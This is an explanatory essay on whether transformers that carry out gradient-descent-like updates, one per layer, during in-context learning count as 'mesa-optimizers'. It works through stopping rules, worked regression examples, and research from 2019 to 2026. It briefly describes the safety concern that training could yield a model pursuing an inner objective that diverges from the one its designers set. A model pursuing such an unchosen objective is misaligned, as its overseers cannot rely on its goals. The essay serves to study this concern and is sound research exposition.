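# Fixed-depth computation and open-ended search in transformers: does a preset number of update steps count as optimization?

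## What is being asked, and which terms does it need?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It turns an input into an output by passing it through a stack of layers. Its designers fix the number of layers before training. Researchers have found that a trained transformer can sometimes improve an answer step by step, one step per layer, much as a standard optimization algorithm would. This is relevant to an older concern in AI safety that training might produce a model that is itself an optimizer (a "mesa-optimizer"), with an objective nobody chose. Whether a transformer that works this way counts as an optimizer depends on the definition, and in particular on whether the definition includes a requirement about how a computation ends.

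Two programs look for the number that minimizes some error by repeatedly taking a step in the direction that reduces it. One halts after five steps, however large the error still is, while the other continues until the error falls below a chosen limit, which may never happen. Both compute each step with the same code, so their early steps are identical if they start from the same place. A transformer that runs once resembles the five-step program because it applies the same number of layers to every input. Does the difference in when the programs stop decide whether the computation is optimization, or does it only affect how good the answer is?

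### Losses, gradients and steps

Machine learning calls the error a loss: a number that measures how wrong a model's predictions are. A common choice is the squared error, which von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, write for a simple linear predictor as

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

Here there are N examples, each pairing an input xᵢ with a correct label yᵢ. The predictor multiplies the input by W, and the loss averages the squared misses. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest as W changes, so a gradient step moves W a little way in the opposite direction:

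new W = W − η × (gradient of L at W)

The factor η is the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes. Gradient descent is this step, repeated.

In a small case, a predictor with a single weight w is fitted to two examples, the input 1 with label 2 and the input −1 with label −2. The loss is ½(w − 2)² and the gradient is w − 2, so the best weight is 2. Starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5, each step covers half the remaining distance, so w goes to 1, then 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and 1.9375. The loss falls to a quarter of its value each time, from 2 at the start to about 0.002 after five steps. Lall and Boyd warn in their Stanford lecture *Optimization* that too large a learning rate can make the objective go up and that too small a rate makes progress slow. Here, a rate of 2.5 would move w from 0 to 5 on the first step and raise the loss from 2 to 4.5.

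The number of steps the open-ended program takes depends on the examples. Suppose it stops once the loss falls below 0.01. On the pair above it takes four steps, one fewer than the five-step program. With labels of 200 and −200 it needs eleven, while the five-step program halts at w = 193.75 with a loss of about 19.5. If the two examples contradict each other, say input 1 with label 2 and input 1 with label 4, no weight fits both. The lowest possible loss is then 0.5, at w = 3, so the open-ended program never halts.

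Programmers know the contrast as the difference between a "for" loop, whose number of repetitions is fixed before it starts, and a "while" loop, which repeats until some condition holds. A program whose only loops are "for" loops always terminates, but one with a "while" loop might not.

Textbook descriptions of gradient descent do not settle which sort of loop it is. Tibshirani's course slides, *Gradient Descent*, give a starting point and the update formula, followed by the instruction "Stop at some point". Lall and Boyd give a more specific stopping rule, the condition that ends the iteration. Their rule is to halt when the gradient is smaller than a set tolerance or the number of steps reaches a maximum. Neither condition refers to the size of the loss. A tiny gradient means only that the loss is nearly flat at that point. A convex (bowl-shaped) loss is flat only at its minimum, but other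 losses can be flat elsewhere too. On the contradictory pair above, this rule would halt close to w = 3, even though the loss there is 0.5.

The version of the algorithm in that lecture does compute the loss at every step, but not to decide when to stop. If the loss went down, it keeps the tentative step. Otherwise, it discards the step and halves the learning rate. So a procedure can evaluate its objective throughout and still stop for a reason unrelated to the objective's value.

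Some optimization software can stop either at a target score or when its budget runs out. *PSY-TaLiRo* (2021) describes a toolbox that searches for inputs on which a software-controlled machine violates its requirements. In one mode, the toolbox's optimizer stops at the first negative score, which marks a violation. In another, it keeps looking for lower scores until it has used up its execution budget.

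### Layers, the residual stream and in-context learning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then sends the vectors through a series of blocks, here called layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from earlier tokens into the vectors of later ones. A small network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each token's vector separately.

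Each of the two parts reads the token's current vector, computes something, and adds the result to the vector instead of overwriting it. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers, and what one layer adds persists unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a prediction of the next token.

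A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and the depth is the number of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers. It applies all 96 whether it is predicting the word after "once upon a" or the next move in a difficult chess position.

During training, an algorithm of the gradient-descent family adjusts the network's weights over a very large number of examples. In a forward pass, the weights stay fixed and only the vectors in the residual stream change. A model can still pick up a new task in use. If a prompt contains a few input-label pairs that follow some rule, then a new input, the model may produce the label that the rule requires, even though the rule appeared only in the prompt. This is in-context learning, which von Oswald and colleagues define as the ability to adjust predictions flexibly based on data in the input. They report that simplified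 transformers with K layers, trained on regression problems, match K steps of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, and they call the resulting networks mesa-optimizers.

Engineers had been deliberately building networks of this kind for more than a decade, using a technique called algorithm unrolling. *LASE* (2024), a paper on learned representations of graphs, credits the technique to Gregor and LeCun in 2010. It describes unrolling as cutting an iterative algorithm short and turning each iteration into one layer, so that a forward pass carries out a finite number of iterations. The benefit is speed. The same paper reports that Gregor and LeCun's unrolled version of a solver for images matched the original's results about 20 times faster. *Algorithm Unrolling* (2019), a survey of the technique, points out that an ordinary network that nobody built as an algorithm can also be interpreted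 as an iterative procedure with finitely many steps, each with its own parameters.

That last condition, separate parameters for every step, is optional. A looped transformer applies one block of layers repeatedly, which *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes as decoupling the effective depth from the number of parameters. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026) calls each application an iteration and the largest number used in training the cap. A model with a cap of eight can also run for three iterations, because the number of iterations is a setting and not part of the trained weights. Chain of thought instead lengthens the computation by having the model write intermediate text and read it back before answering, and each token it writes requires another forward pass.

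### What the 2019 definition requires

The vocabulary of mesa-optimization comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Under their definition, a system is an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or the like, "looking for those elements that score high according to some objective function", and explicitly represents that function within itself. The definition depends on the algorithm the system runs, so good results alone don't make it an optimizer. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but runs no search. A human designer did the searching earlier, looking through possible tools for one that would hold water. In their view, an ordinary image classifier is generally like the bottle cap, because training has optimized it to make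 few errors but it does no optimizing itself.

Training a neural network is a search through possible weights for those that give a low loss, so the training algorithm meets the definition. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. If the trained network also runs an optimization algorithm, such as predicting the outcomes of several plans and picking the best, it is a mesa-optimizer and its criterion is the mesa-objective. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", so it means below instead of above.) The term refers to the whole network and does not imply a separate agent inside it. The safety concern is that programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective. Training keeps whatever performed well on the training data, and a network can perform well there even if its mesa-objective diverges from the base objective elsewhere.

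The definition requires a search, a space to search and an explicit objective, but it sets no condition on when or why the search ends. Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists. When they discuss which architectures favour mesa-optimization, they say that a network that can store intermediate results has more time to complete its computation than one that must finish by the time it produces its output. They argue that this makes mesa-optimizers more likely, but they do not include it in the definition.

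The LessWrong forum post *clarifying mesa optimization* says that transformers very likely cannot carry out optimization of variable length, such as a tree search, which explores branching sequences of moves. It also says that current transformers already do mesa-optimization, but not well enough for meaningful long-term planning.

### Four properties of an ending

Phrases like "fixed depth" and "open-ended search" each bundle several properties together, and at least four of them can come apart.

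Whether the number of steps is preset, meaning settled before the first step, is a separate question from whether it varies with the input. A program could count the examples in the prompt and then take exactly that many gradient steps, so its step count would be preset for each run but vary with the prompt. Wu and colleagues mention a related arrangement in language models, where a routing mechanism sends some tokens through more layers than others under a compute budget fixed during training.

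Another property is whether the system itself decides when to stop, meaning only that something computed during the run triggers the end. If an operator sets a looped transformer to three iterations for easy questions and eight for hard ones, the depth varies, but the operator decides it. A halting head moves that decision inside the model. Wu and colleagues describe it as a small extra layer that reads a token's state after each iteration and outputs a probability that the token should stop there. A separate exit rule ends the computation once those probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 90%.

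The remaining property is whether the decision to stop tests the objective. A halting head outputs a learned signal. Training might make this signal track the quality of the answer, but the design does not require the head to compute an error and compare it with a limit. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) describes a rule that uses no learned signal and ends the loop when two successive states are close enough together. The model has then nearly reached a fixed point, a state that another application of the block would leave unchanged. This rule tests whether the computation has settled, which can happen even when the answer is bad.

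| System | Steps preset? | Number varies with input? | System decides when to stop? | Decision tests the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent for five steps | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ordinary transformer, one forward pass | Yes | No | No | No |
| One gradient step per example in the prompt | Yes, once the prompt is known | Yes | No | No |
| Routing of tokens under a preset budget | In total | Yes, by token | Only how to share out the budget | No |
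| Looped transformer with a halting head | Only a cap | Yes | Yes | Not by design: learned signal |
| Looped transformer that stops near a fixed point | At most a cap | Yes | Yes | No: change between states |
| Gradient descent until the gradient is small | Only a cap | Yes | Yes | No: slope of the loss |
| Gradient descent until the loss is below a limit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the program in the last row performs open-ended search in the full sense. Its step count is not fixed in advance, and it stops when a candidate passes the program's own test. The systems in the three rows above it use different amounts of computation for different inputs and stop on a condition they compute themselves, so an outside observer could easily mistake them for open-ended search.

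The last column also depends on which objective is meant, and here it refers to the objective of the system's own search, which in a mesa-optimizer is the mesa-objective. A language model's base objective scores its prediction against the true next token, which is not available when the model is in use, so no stopping rule could check the prediction against it. However, the examples in the prompt include both inputs and labels, so a network could in principle compute its loss on them and continue until the loss was small.

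## How can a fixed stack of layers carry out gradient descent?

A forward pass doesn't change a network's weights. If a transformer fits a model to the examples in its prompt, that model has to be represented in the residual stream, and the layers have to improve it there. Von Oswald and colleagues found a simple way to do this, in which the network changes the labels and never writes down the fitted weight W.

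### Moving the labels instead of the weight

For the squared-error loss L(W), one gradient step with learning rate η changes the weight by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

When inputs and labels are single numbers, the transpose (ᵀ) has no effect. After the step, the error on example i is (W + ΔW)xᵢ − yᵢ, which equals Wxᵢ − (yᵢ − ΔWxᵢ). Keeping W fixed and subtracting ΔWxᵢ from each label therefore gives the same errors, and the same loss, as updating W.

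Each example's label is then the error that remains after the fit so far. This suits a transformer because its layers add to each token's vector.

The test input, often called the query, has an x but no label. Its label slot starts at −W₀x, where W₀ is the starting weight, or at zero if W₀ is zero. Each step subtracts ΔWx from this slot, as it does from the others. The slot therefore always holds minus the current prediction, and multiplying it by −1 at the end gives the final prediction.

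### The attention layer that makes the change

In an attention layer, each token's vector produces three further vectors through matrix multiplication: a query, a key and a value. Token j compares its query with the key of every token i by taking their dot product, and the layer adds to token j the sum of all the values, weighted by these scores. A standard transformer first passes the scores through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. Von Oswald and colleagues left the softmax out, which makes the layer "linear self-attention". They put each input and its label together in one token and chose the matrices as follows:

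- The key and query matrices keep only the input part of the token, so the score between tokens i and j is xᵢ · xⱼ.
- The value matrix computes W₀xᵢ − yᵢ, the current error on example i.
- A final projection matrix multiplies the result by η/N.

Token j's label slot therefore changes by (η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ · xⱼ), which equals −ΔWxⱼ, the change required by the gradient step. Every token's slot changes at the same time. The sum excludes the test token because its slot holds a prediction rather than a label.

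A second layer of the same design takes the next gradient step using the reduced labels from the first layer, so K layers carry out K steps.

### Five layers on two examples

Suppose a prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the test input x = 3. The rule is y = 2x, so the right answer is 6. The starting weight is 0 and the learning rate is 0.2. In the first layer, the values are −2 and −4, and the projection multiplies by 0.2/2 = 0.1. The test token's slot changes by 0.1 × (−2 × 1 × 3 − 4 × 2 × 3) = −3, which makes the prediction 3. The remaining layers repeat the calculation on what is left of the labels.

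| Layers applied | Implied W | Label slot of (1, 2) | Label slot of (2, 4) | Prediction for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 5.625 |
| 5 | 1.9375 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 5.8125 |

A five-layer network outputs 5.8125. After the last layer, the label slots still hold errors of 0.0625 and 0.125, so the residual stream contains evidence that the fit is incomplete. No part of the network uses these errors to determine whether to continue, and no layer squares and averages them to compute the loss.

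The missing check matters more when the steps go wrong. Suppose the prompt has the same rule but inputs twice as large, (2, 4) and (4, 8). The loss is now four times as steeply curved, so a rate of 0.2 overshoots and W goes 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, 4. The network outputs 12 instead of 6, even though the errors in its label slots are as large as they were at the start.

### Does training find this solution?

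The construction only shows that suitable weights exist. To test whether ordinary training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained small networks on a stream of regression tasks, none of them repeated. In most experiments, each task had ten examples, each with an input of ten numbers between −1 and 1 and a single label. A new random linear rule generated the labels for each task, without noise. The training loss was the squared error on the task's test input.

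"Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent" first compares a single linear attention layer with one gradient step from W = 0, using the learning rate that worked best across 10,000 tasks. On new tasks the two had the same loss, about 0.2, and made almost the same predictions. Their responses to changes in the test input also had almost the same direction (a cosine similarity close to 1), so the two linear models are nearly the same up to scale.

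Different algorithms can produce the same outputs, so the researchers also compared the weights. After a simple rescaling, the trained matrices visibly resembled the constructed ones, and a network that used the average of the two sets of weights performed as well as either. On inputs larger than any in training, the trained layer's performance declined along with the gradient step's. These results are good evidence that the layer had learned a gradient step.

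*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single linear attention layer can do no better on this kind of problem than one step of gradient descent. Successful training should therefore produce that step, which makes the match between trained layers and gradient descent less surprising. The proof gives little reason to expect the same algorithm in a network that can compute more than a single linear layer can.

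### More layers, and a better algorithm than gradient descent

With more than one layer, the trained networks outperformed plain gradient descent and so no longer matched it. Von Oswald and colleagues first trained a recurrent network that applied one layer twice. It beat two steps of gradient descent, and it matched gradient descent less closely as training went on. They then found that the network did match a variant of gradient descent, which they named GD++.

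GD++ changes the inputs as well as the labels. Each layer also replaces every input xⱼ by

(I − γXXᵀ)xⱼ

where X contains all the inputs in the prompt, I is the identity matrix and γ is a single adjustable number. The purpose is to even out the curvature of the loss. A loss over ten weights may curve steeply in one direction and gently in another, and plain gradient descent has to use a rate small enough for the steep direction, which makes it slow in the gentle one. The ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature is the condition number. Under GD++, a curvature of λ becomes λ(1 − γλ)², which shrinks large values proportionally much more than small ones.

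For prompts with 50 examples, von Oswald and colleagues report curvatures between 0.666 and 10.845 across 10,000 tasks, and a learned γ of 0.056. With these values, the formula reduces the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest from about 16 to about 4.

Von Oswald and colleagues next trained a five-layer network in which each layer had its own weights. To match it, they had to give GD++ a separate learning rate and γ for each of the five steps, ten numbers in all. The match was then almost perfect and the loss was close to zero. A recurrent network that applied one layer ten times did worse than the five-layer one. They attribute this to the recurrent network's lack of separate settings for each step.

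GD++ was fitted after ordinary gradient descent failed to match the trained networks, so its adjustable numbers could explain the better fit. For the recurrent networks, there is decent evidence against this: GD++ has only two adjustable numbers, its curvature correction is visible in the trained weights, and averaging the trained and constructed weights still works. The evidence is weaker for the five-layer networks, where the same simple averaging raised the loss. It is mostly that the trained networks and GD++ behave alike, and they matched less well on inputs far outside the training range.

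### Training tunes the steps for a given depth

The learning rates in these networks are learned as part of the weights, not set by hand. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that training can adjust them to give the greatest average reduction in loss for a fixed number of steps. The number of steps therefore affects what each step does as well as when the procedure stops, and a shallower or deeper network would learn different steps.

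Suppose that training includes only two kinds of task, the pair (1, 2), (2, 4) and the pair with doubled inputs, (2, 4), (4, 8), and that the network has two layers. The correct value of W is 2 for both tasks, and the best learning rates are 0.4 in the first layer and 0.1 in the second. On the original pair, the first layer moves W from 0 to 2 and the second leaves it there. On the doubled pair, the first layer moves W from 0 to 8, which raises the loss from 20 to 180, and the second brings it back to exactly 2.

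The trained networks may not use a schedule this extreme. But a network that learns its rates for a known number of steps is free to make the intermediate results worse if that improves the final one, so there is no guarantee that it could stop early with a usable answer. (Whether more repetitions than in training help is a separate matter, which comes up with looped transformers.)

*On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) later proved that L layers can carry out L steps of gradient descent from any starting point, with a matrix of learning rates at each layer instead of a single number. This is *preconditioned* gradient descent, in which a step can be longer in some directions than in others. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), a review of this work, Ahn and colleagues showed that a transformer trained to its optimum implements one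 such step, and that stacked attention layers can each perform another.

### Depth without gradient steps

A fixed stack of layers can also solve these problems without gradient descent. For the two examples above, the formula Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ² gives the best weight directly, 10/5 = 2. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs linear attention layers that compute the formula for fitting a line. These layers each compute part of the formula instead of improving a candidate answer from one layer to the next. So finding that a transformer fits its examples well doesn't show that it does so by repeated improvement.

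In parallel work, *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer can take a gradient step on one example using a constant number of layers, so one step may take several layers. They also showed that it can update an exact solution to include one more example. For the exact solution, the number of updates depends on the number of examples, not on how precise the answer has to be.

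Akyürek and colleagues then trained transformers on eight-dimensional regression. Their best model had 16 layers and the usual softmax attention. On noise-free data, its predictions agreed closely with least squares, the exact best fit, and much less closely with a single gradient step. When they added noise to the labels, its predictions matched ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls the weights towards zero, with the right amount of pull for the noise level. The algorithm that best matched the model's predictions also changed with the number of layers.

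Akyürek and colleagues compared a 16-layer transformer with a single step of gradient descent, so this comparison doesn't show that larger transformers switch from gradient descent to an exact method. Many gradient steps from zero on noise-free data also lead to the least-squares answer, so we can't distinguish a long run of steps from an exact formula by the outputs alone. They also recovered the fitted weights and the products of inputs and labels from the network's late layers. But both gradient descent and exact methods need these quantities, and Akyürek and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

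### How far the match extends to standard transformers

The cleanest results depend on several simplifications, and the match gets worse as they go.

Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax attention head could not match one gradient step. Softmax weights are always positive, while the scores in the construction can be negative. For small scores, the exponential in softmax is roughly one plus the score, and the "one" adds an error to the sum. Two heads can cancel this error if one subtracts from the other, and the trained two-head layers showed this pattern in their weights. These layers came much closer to gradient descent but still had trouble reaching its loss. Adding layer normalization, which standard transformers use to keep vectors at a similar scale, reduced performance and made the match to gradient descent worse.

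More recent theory suggests that softmax is less of an obstacle when the prompt is long. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) argues that softmax attention then behaves like linear attention. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) proves that, as the prompt grows, the output of one softmax head points in the same direction as one gradient step on a linear regression loss. However, both results concern the long-prompt limit, and a typical prompt with a handful of examples is far from it.

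Putting each input and its label in one token is another simplification, since text doesn't arrive that way. When von Oswald and colleagues gave inputs and labels separate tokens, a two-layer network matched only one gradient step. Its first layer apparently copied the labels to their inputs, leaving only the second to take the gradient step. The number of layers is therefore an upper limit on the number of steps in this scheme, and any layers that prepare the data leave fewer for gradient steps.

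The restriction to straight-line rules is easier to lift. If an MLP transforms the inputs before attention, the same gradient step can fit a linear model to the transformed inputs. That model may be a curved function of the original inputs. On sine waves, a network with one MLP and one attention layer behaved much like a learned transformation followed by one gradient step.

### Do language models do this?

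Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesize that in-context learning in language models works through similar mechanisms, but they expect their results on linear attention to explain "a limited part of a complex process". The dispute that followed is partly about what "gradient descent" means.

In the experiments above, the gradient belongs to a small linear model implicit in the residual stream. Dai and colleagues made a much stronger claim about GPT-type language models in 2023. They argued that reading examples in a prompt has an effect like fine-tuning the language model's own weights on those examples by gradient descent. As evidence, they measured how similarly the two procedures changed the model's internal states.

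Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the measurements and added untrained models, which Dai and colleagues had not tested. They computed the cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) between the change that the examples make to the attention outputs and the change that fine-tuning makes. An untrained model can't learn from a prompt, so any similarity it shows must come from something else. Across five text-classification datasets, the similarity averages about 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained model.

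They also found a flaw in the original measure. It rescaled the vectors before subtracting them, so two random changes could score 0.25. On a corrected comparison of attention patterns, the trained model did score higher on average, at about 0.22 against 0.15, but not on every dataset.

Deutch and colleagues also object that a forward pass and ordinary fine-tuning differ in their order of computation. In a forward pass, what happens at layer 5 can depend only on layers 1 to 4, whereas in fine-tuning, the change to layer 5 depends on a gradient that travels back from the end of the network through all the later layers. They call the restriction on the forward pass layer causality, and they designed a version of gradient descent that obeys it. This version makes a prediction from each layer's own output and updates the layer to improve that prediction. With this change, the average similarity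 to in-context learning for attention outputs over six datasets rose from 0.10 to 0.17, but was still low.

This is strong evidence against the claim by Dai and colleagues, but it has very little bearing on the construction of von Oswald and colleagues. Deutch and colleagues themselves note that work on small regression networks usually concerns gradients of a shallow implicit model, where layer causality is not a problem. In the worked example, each layer computes its step from the label slots as the previous layer left them.

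Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, challenge both versions, mainly because the regression networks and language models are trained differently. The regression networks were trained only on regression tasks, each a set of examples followed by a test input, so training directly rewarded learning from examples. A language model is trained to predict ordinary text, and its ability to learn from a prompt emerges as a by-product. So although some transformer weights implement gradient descent, language-model training may not produce them.

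I find this persuasive as a limit on what the regression experiments can prove.

 Their more specific arguments vary in strength.

The projection matrix contains η/N, so the number of examples is built into it, but a real prompt can have any number. In the worked example, the network is set up for two examples, and repeating the same pair four times in the prompt would make W swing between 0 and 4 forever. A language model that learned this way would have to adjust its step size to the number of examples in the prompt, and the construction doesn't include a way to do that.

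Their comparison of weights is less convincing. At the size of LLaMa-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, while the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. But von Oswald and colleagues point out that only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction. Many denser matrices have the same products, so counting zeros can't rule the algorithm out.

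Shen and colleagues also tested sensitivity to order. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order because it adds up their contributions. LLaMa-7B's outputs changed noticeably when the same eight examples appeared in ten different orders, more than they did after fine-tuning with methods that process examples one at a time. This counts against exact batch gradient descent, but an approximate version is still possible because each token in a language model can attend only to earlier tokens. Over several layers, the remaining errors can then depend on the order, even if every layer approximates a gradient step. According to *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (2023), this one-way attention also makes in-context learning worse than it could be.

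Finally, Shen and colleagues gave LLaMa-7B between one and eight examples, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, and compared the ten most probable next tokens. The two methods consistently overlapped less than two orderings of the same prompt did. However, versions of the model fine-tuned with different learning rates and training lengths also mostly had little overlap with each other, so a low score doesn't reliably indicate a different algorithm. The fine-tuning also ran until it converged, for 200 passes over the examples, which a model that takes at most one step per layer could not do in a single forward pass.

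Accuracy results from Shen and colleagues point to a different explanation for much of what language models do with examples. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy on a news-classification dataset, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%, which is comparable to what prompting achieves with only a few. The researchers suggest that the model may recognize the task from the examples and then use what it learned in training. A prompt that pairs Japan with yen and India with rupee indicates that the task is to name a country's currency, but it doesn't supply the currency of Mexico. Fitting a regression line is different because the rule appears only in the prompt.

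### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most of the regression work assumes that the rules' weights average zero, which makes zero the natural place to start. If the weights average 5 instead, a sensible learner should start from 5, and in the worked example the test token's slot should begin at −15. In *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) show that linear attention without such a starting guess no longer matches one gradient step. A trainable starting guess closes the gap, whereas extra attention heads help only until there is one more head than the input has dimensions, according to their poster for a NeurIPS 2025 workshop.

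They also tested two pretrained language models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on rating how similar two sentences are. Adding an explicit initial guess to the prompt consistently reduced the error. This fits the view that the models improve on a starting point, but it is weak evidence for gradient descent, because a reasonable first guess would help almost any estimation method.

Other recent papers mostly give more examples of what attention *can* do. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that in a simplified setting the effect of a prompt equals one gradient step on a set of weights, and presents this as an existence proof. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) consider prompts that contain a model's earlier attempts and their scores. They construct attention weights that combine the attempts according to score, much as a standard reinforcement-learning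 algorithm would. This matches the algorithm only in the direction of the change, and the match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

There is good evidence that small networks trained on regression take gradient-like steps, one per layer, with no check on the result. Whether pretrained language models do the same is still an open question. To settle it, researchers would need to find quantities inside the model, like the label slots in the worked example, that track the remaining error on the prompt's examples, shrink from layer to layer, and change the answer in the predicted way when altered.

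## What does a fixed number of steps leave unsolved?

A network that takes one gradient step per layer may run out of layers before it fits the data well. How close it gets depends on the shape of the loss. Some problems also need more steps as the input gets longer, whatever algorithm the layers run, so no single depth works for every length.

### How fast the error shrinks

For a single weight, the squared-error loss is a parabola. Apart from a constant, it equals ½λ(w − w*)², where w* is the best weight and λ is the curvature. Its gradient is λ(w − w*), so one step with learning rate η changes the error from w − w* to

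(1 − ηλ)(w − w*)

and k steps multiply the error by (1 − ηλ)ᵏ. The examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) from the five-layer network have a curvature of (1² + 2²)/2 = 2.5. With a rate of 0.2 the factor is 0.5, which is why the error halved in every layer. Doubling the inputs raised the curvature to 10 and made the factor −1, so the error changed sign at each step without getting smaller.

A loss over several weights has perpendicular directions that do not affect one another, and the formula holds along each of them with that direction's curvature. But they all share one learning rate, which the steepest direction, with curvature λmax, limits to less than 2/λmax. At a rate close to this limit, each step leaves about 1 − 2/κ of the error along the flattest direction, where κ is the condition number. Reducing that error to a fraction ε of its starting value takes about (κ/2) ln(1/ε) steps, so a condition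 number ten times as large requires about ten times as many steps.

### A steep direction and a flat one

Suppose the two examples also have a second input, 0.2 in the first and −0.1 in the second, and the rule is y = 2x₁ + 2x₂. The labels are then 2.4 and 3.8. The curvature is still 2.5 for the first weight, but it is (0.2² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.025 for the second, so the condition number is 100. At a learning rate of 0.2, each step halves the error in the first weight but removes only 0.5% of the error in the second.

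| Gradient steps | Error left in first weight | Error left in second weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 5.05 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 97.5% | 0.052 |
| 96 | almost none | 62% | 0.019 |
| 139 | almost none | 49.8% | 0.012 |
| 161 | almost none | 45% | just under 0.01 |
| 919 | almost none | 1% | 0.000005 |

Halving the error in the flat direction takes 139 gradient steps. A network as deep as GPT-3 that took one step in each of its 96 layers would still leave 62% of that error.

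Five steps still cut the loss by 99%, because a flat direction contributes little to the loss. How much the unfinished weight affects the prediction depends on the test input. The right answer is 6 for both (3, 0) and (0, 3), but the five-step prediction is 5.81 for the first and 0.15 for the second. The second coordinate barely varies in the examples, so (0, 3) is very unlike them, and the error would be small on more typical inputs.

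An open-ended program has the same problem to a lesser degree. If it runs until the loss is below 0.01, it stops after 161 steps on this prompt with 45% of the second weight's error remaining.

### What training can make up for

The best constant rate for these two curvatures is 2/(2.5 + 0.025), or about 0.79. After five steps, it leaves about 90% of the error in both the flat and steep directions. In the steep direction, each step overshoots the minimum and lands almost as far away on the other side.

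Trained networks don't have to use a constant rate. If the flat direction is the same in every task, training can set the network's weights to take a long step along it. A matrix with rates of 0.4 for the first weight and 40 for the second solves the example in one layer.

This doesn't work if the flat direction changes from prompt to prompt, because the network uses the same matrix for all of them. Changing the rate from layer to layer can still help. If every task has exactly the curvatures 2.5 and 0.025, a rate of 0.4 in the first layer and 40 in the second removes all the error, whichever way the directions point. But in a task that has a curvature of 1, the same schedule multiplies the error by −23.4. If the curvatures can lie anywhere between 0.025 and 2.5, even the best schedule of five rates leaves up to 65% of the error.

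To do better than that, the layers must compute a correction from the prompt itself. GD++, the variant that matched von Oswald and colleagues' deeper networks, does this by using the prompt's inputs to even out the curvature.

### Newton's method in the layers

Newton's method corrects for curvature much more thoroughly. With one weight, the best fit is Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ², so the difficulty is dividing by s = Σxᵢ². The iterative version of the method starts from a guess m for 1/s and replaces it with 2m − sm², which needs only multiplication and subtraction. If the guess has a relative error of r = 1 − sm, the new guess has an error of

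1 − s(2m − sm²) = (1 − sm)² = r²

A Newton step squares the error, whereas a gradient step multiplies it by a constant. With several weights, a matrix replaces s.

Squaring does very little while r is close to 1. In the two-weight example, a standard starting guess leaves 99.99% of the error in the flat direction, and five Newton steps leave 99.7%, which is worse than five gradient steps. But 13 Newton steps leave 44%, and 16 leave about 0.1%. The number of Newton steps needed grows with the logarithm of the condition number, not with the condition number itself.

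Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* that trained transformers improve at this faster rate. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model with softmax attention on noise-free regression tasks with 20 weights and up to 40 examples. They then froze the model and trained a new readout for each layer to get a prediction from that layer. For each layer, they looked for the number of Newton iterations, and the number of gradient steps, whose errors were most similar to the layer's.

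Between layers 3 and 9, each additional layer matched about three more Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps needed to match the predictions grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. In the last few layers, the predictions nearly matched those of least squares.

Fu and colleagues also tested data with a condition number of 100. Half the directions had 100 times the variance of the other half, and each prompt used a new random rotation, so no fixed matrix of learning rates could compensate for the difference. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer did about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as on evenly scaled data.

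This is strong evidence against plain gradient descent at one step per layer in these networks. Examining every layer also helps with a problem in Akyürek and colleagues' results, where the final outputs alone could not distinguish many gradient steps from an exact method. The evidence for Newton's method in particular is weaker, because BFGS, which also corrects for curvature, lined up with the layers too. Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates "some second-order method". The separately trained readouts also measure what can be extracted linearly from a layer, which may differ from what the next layer uses.

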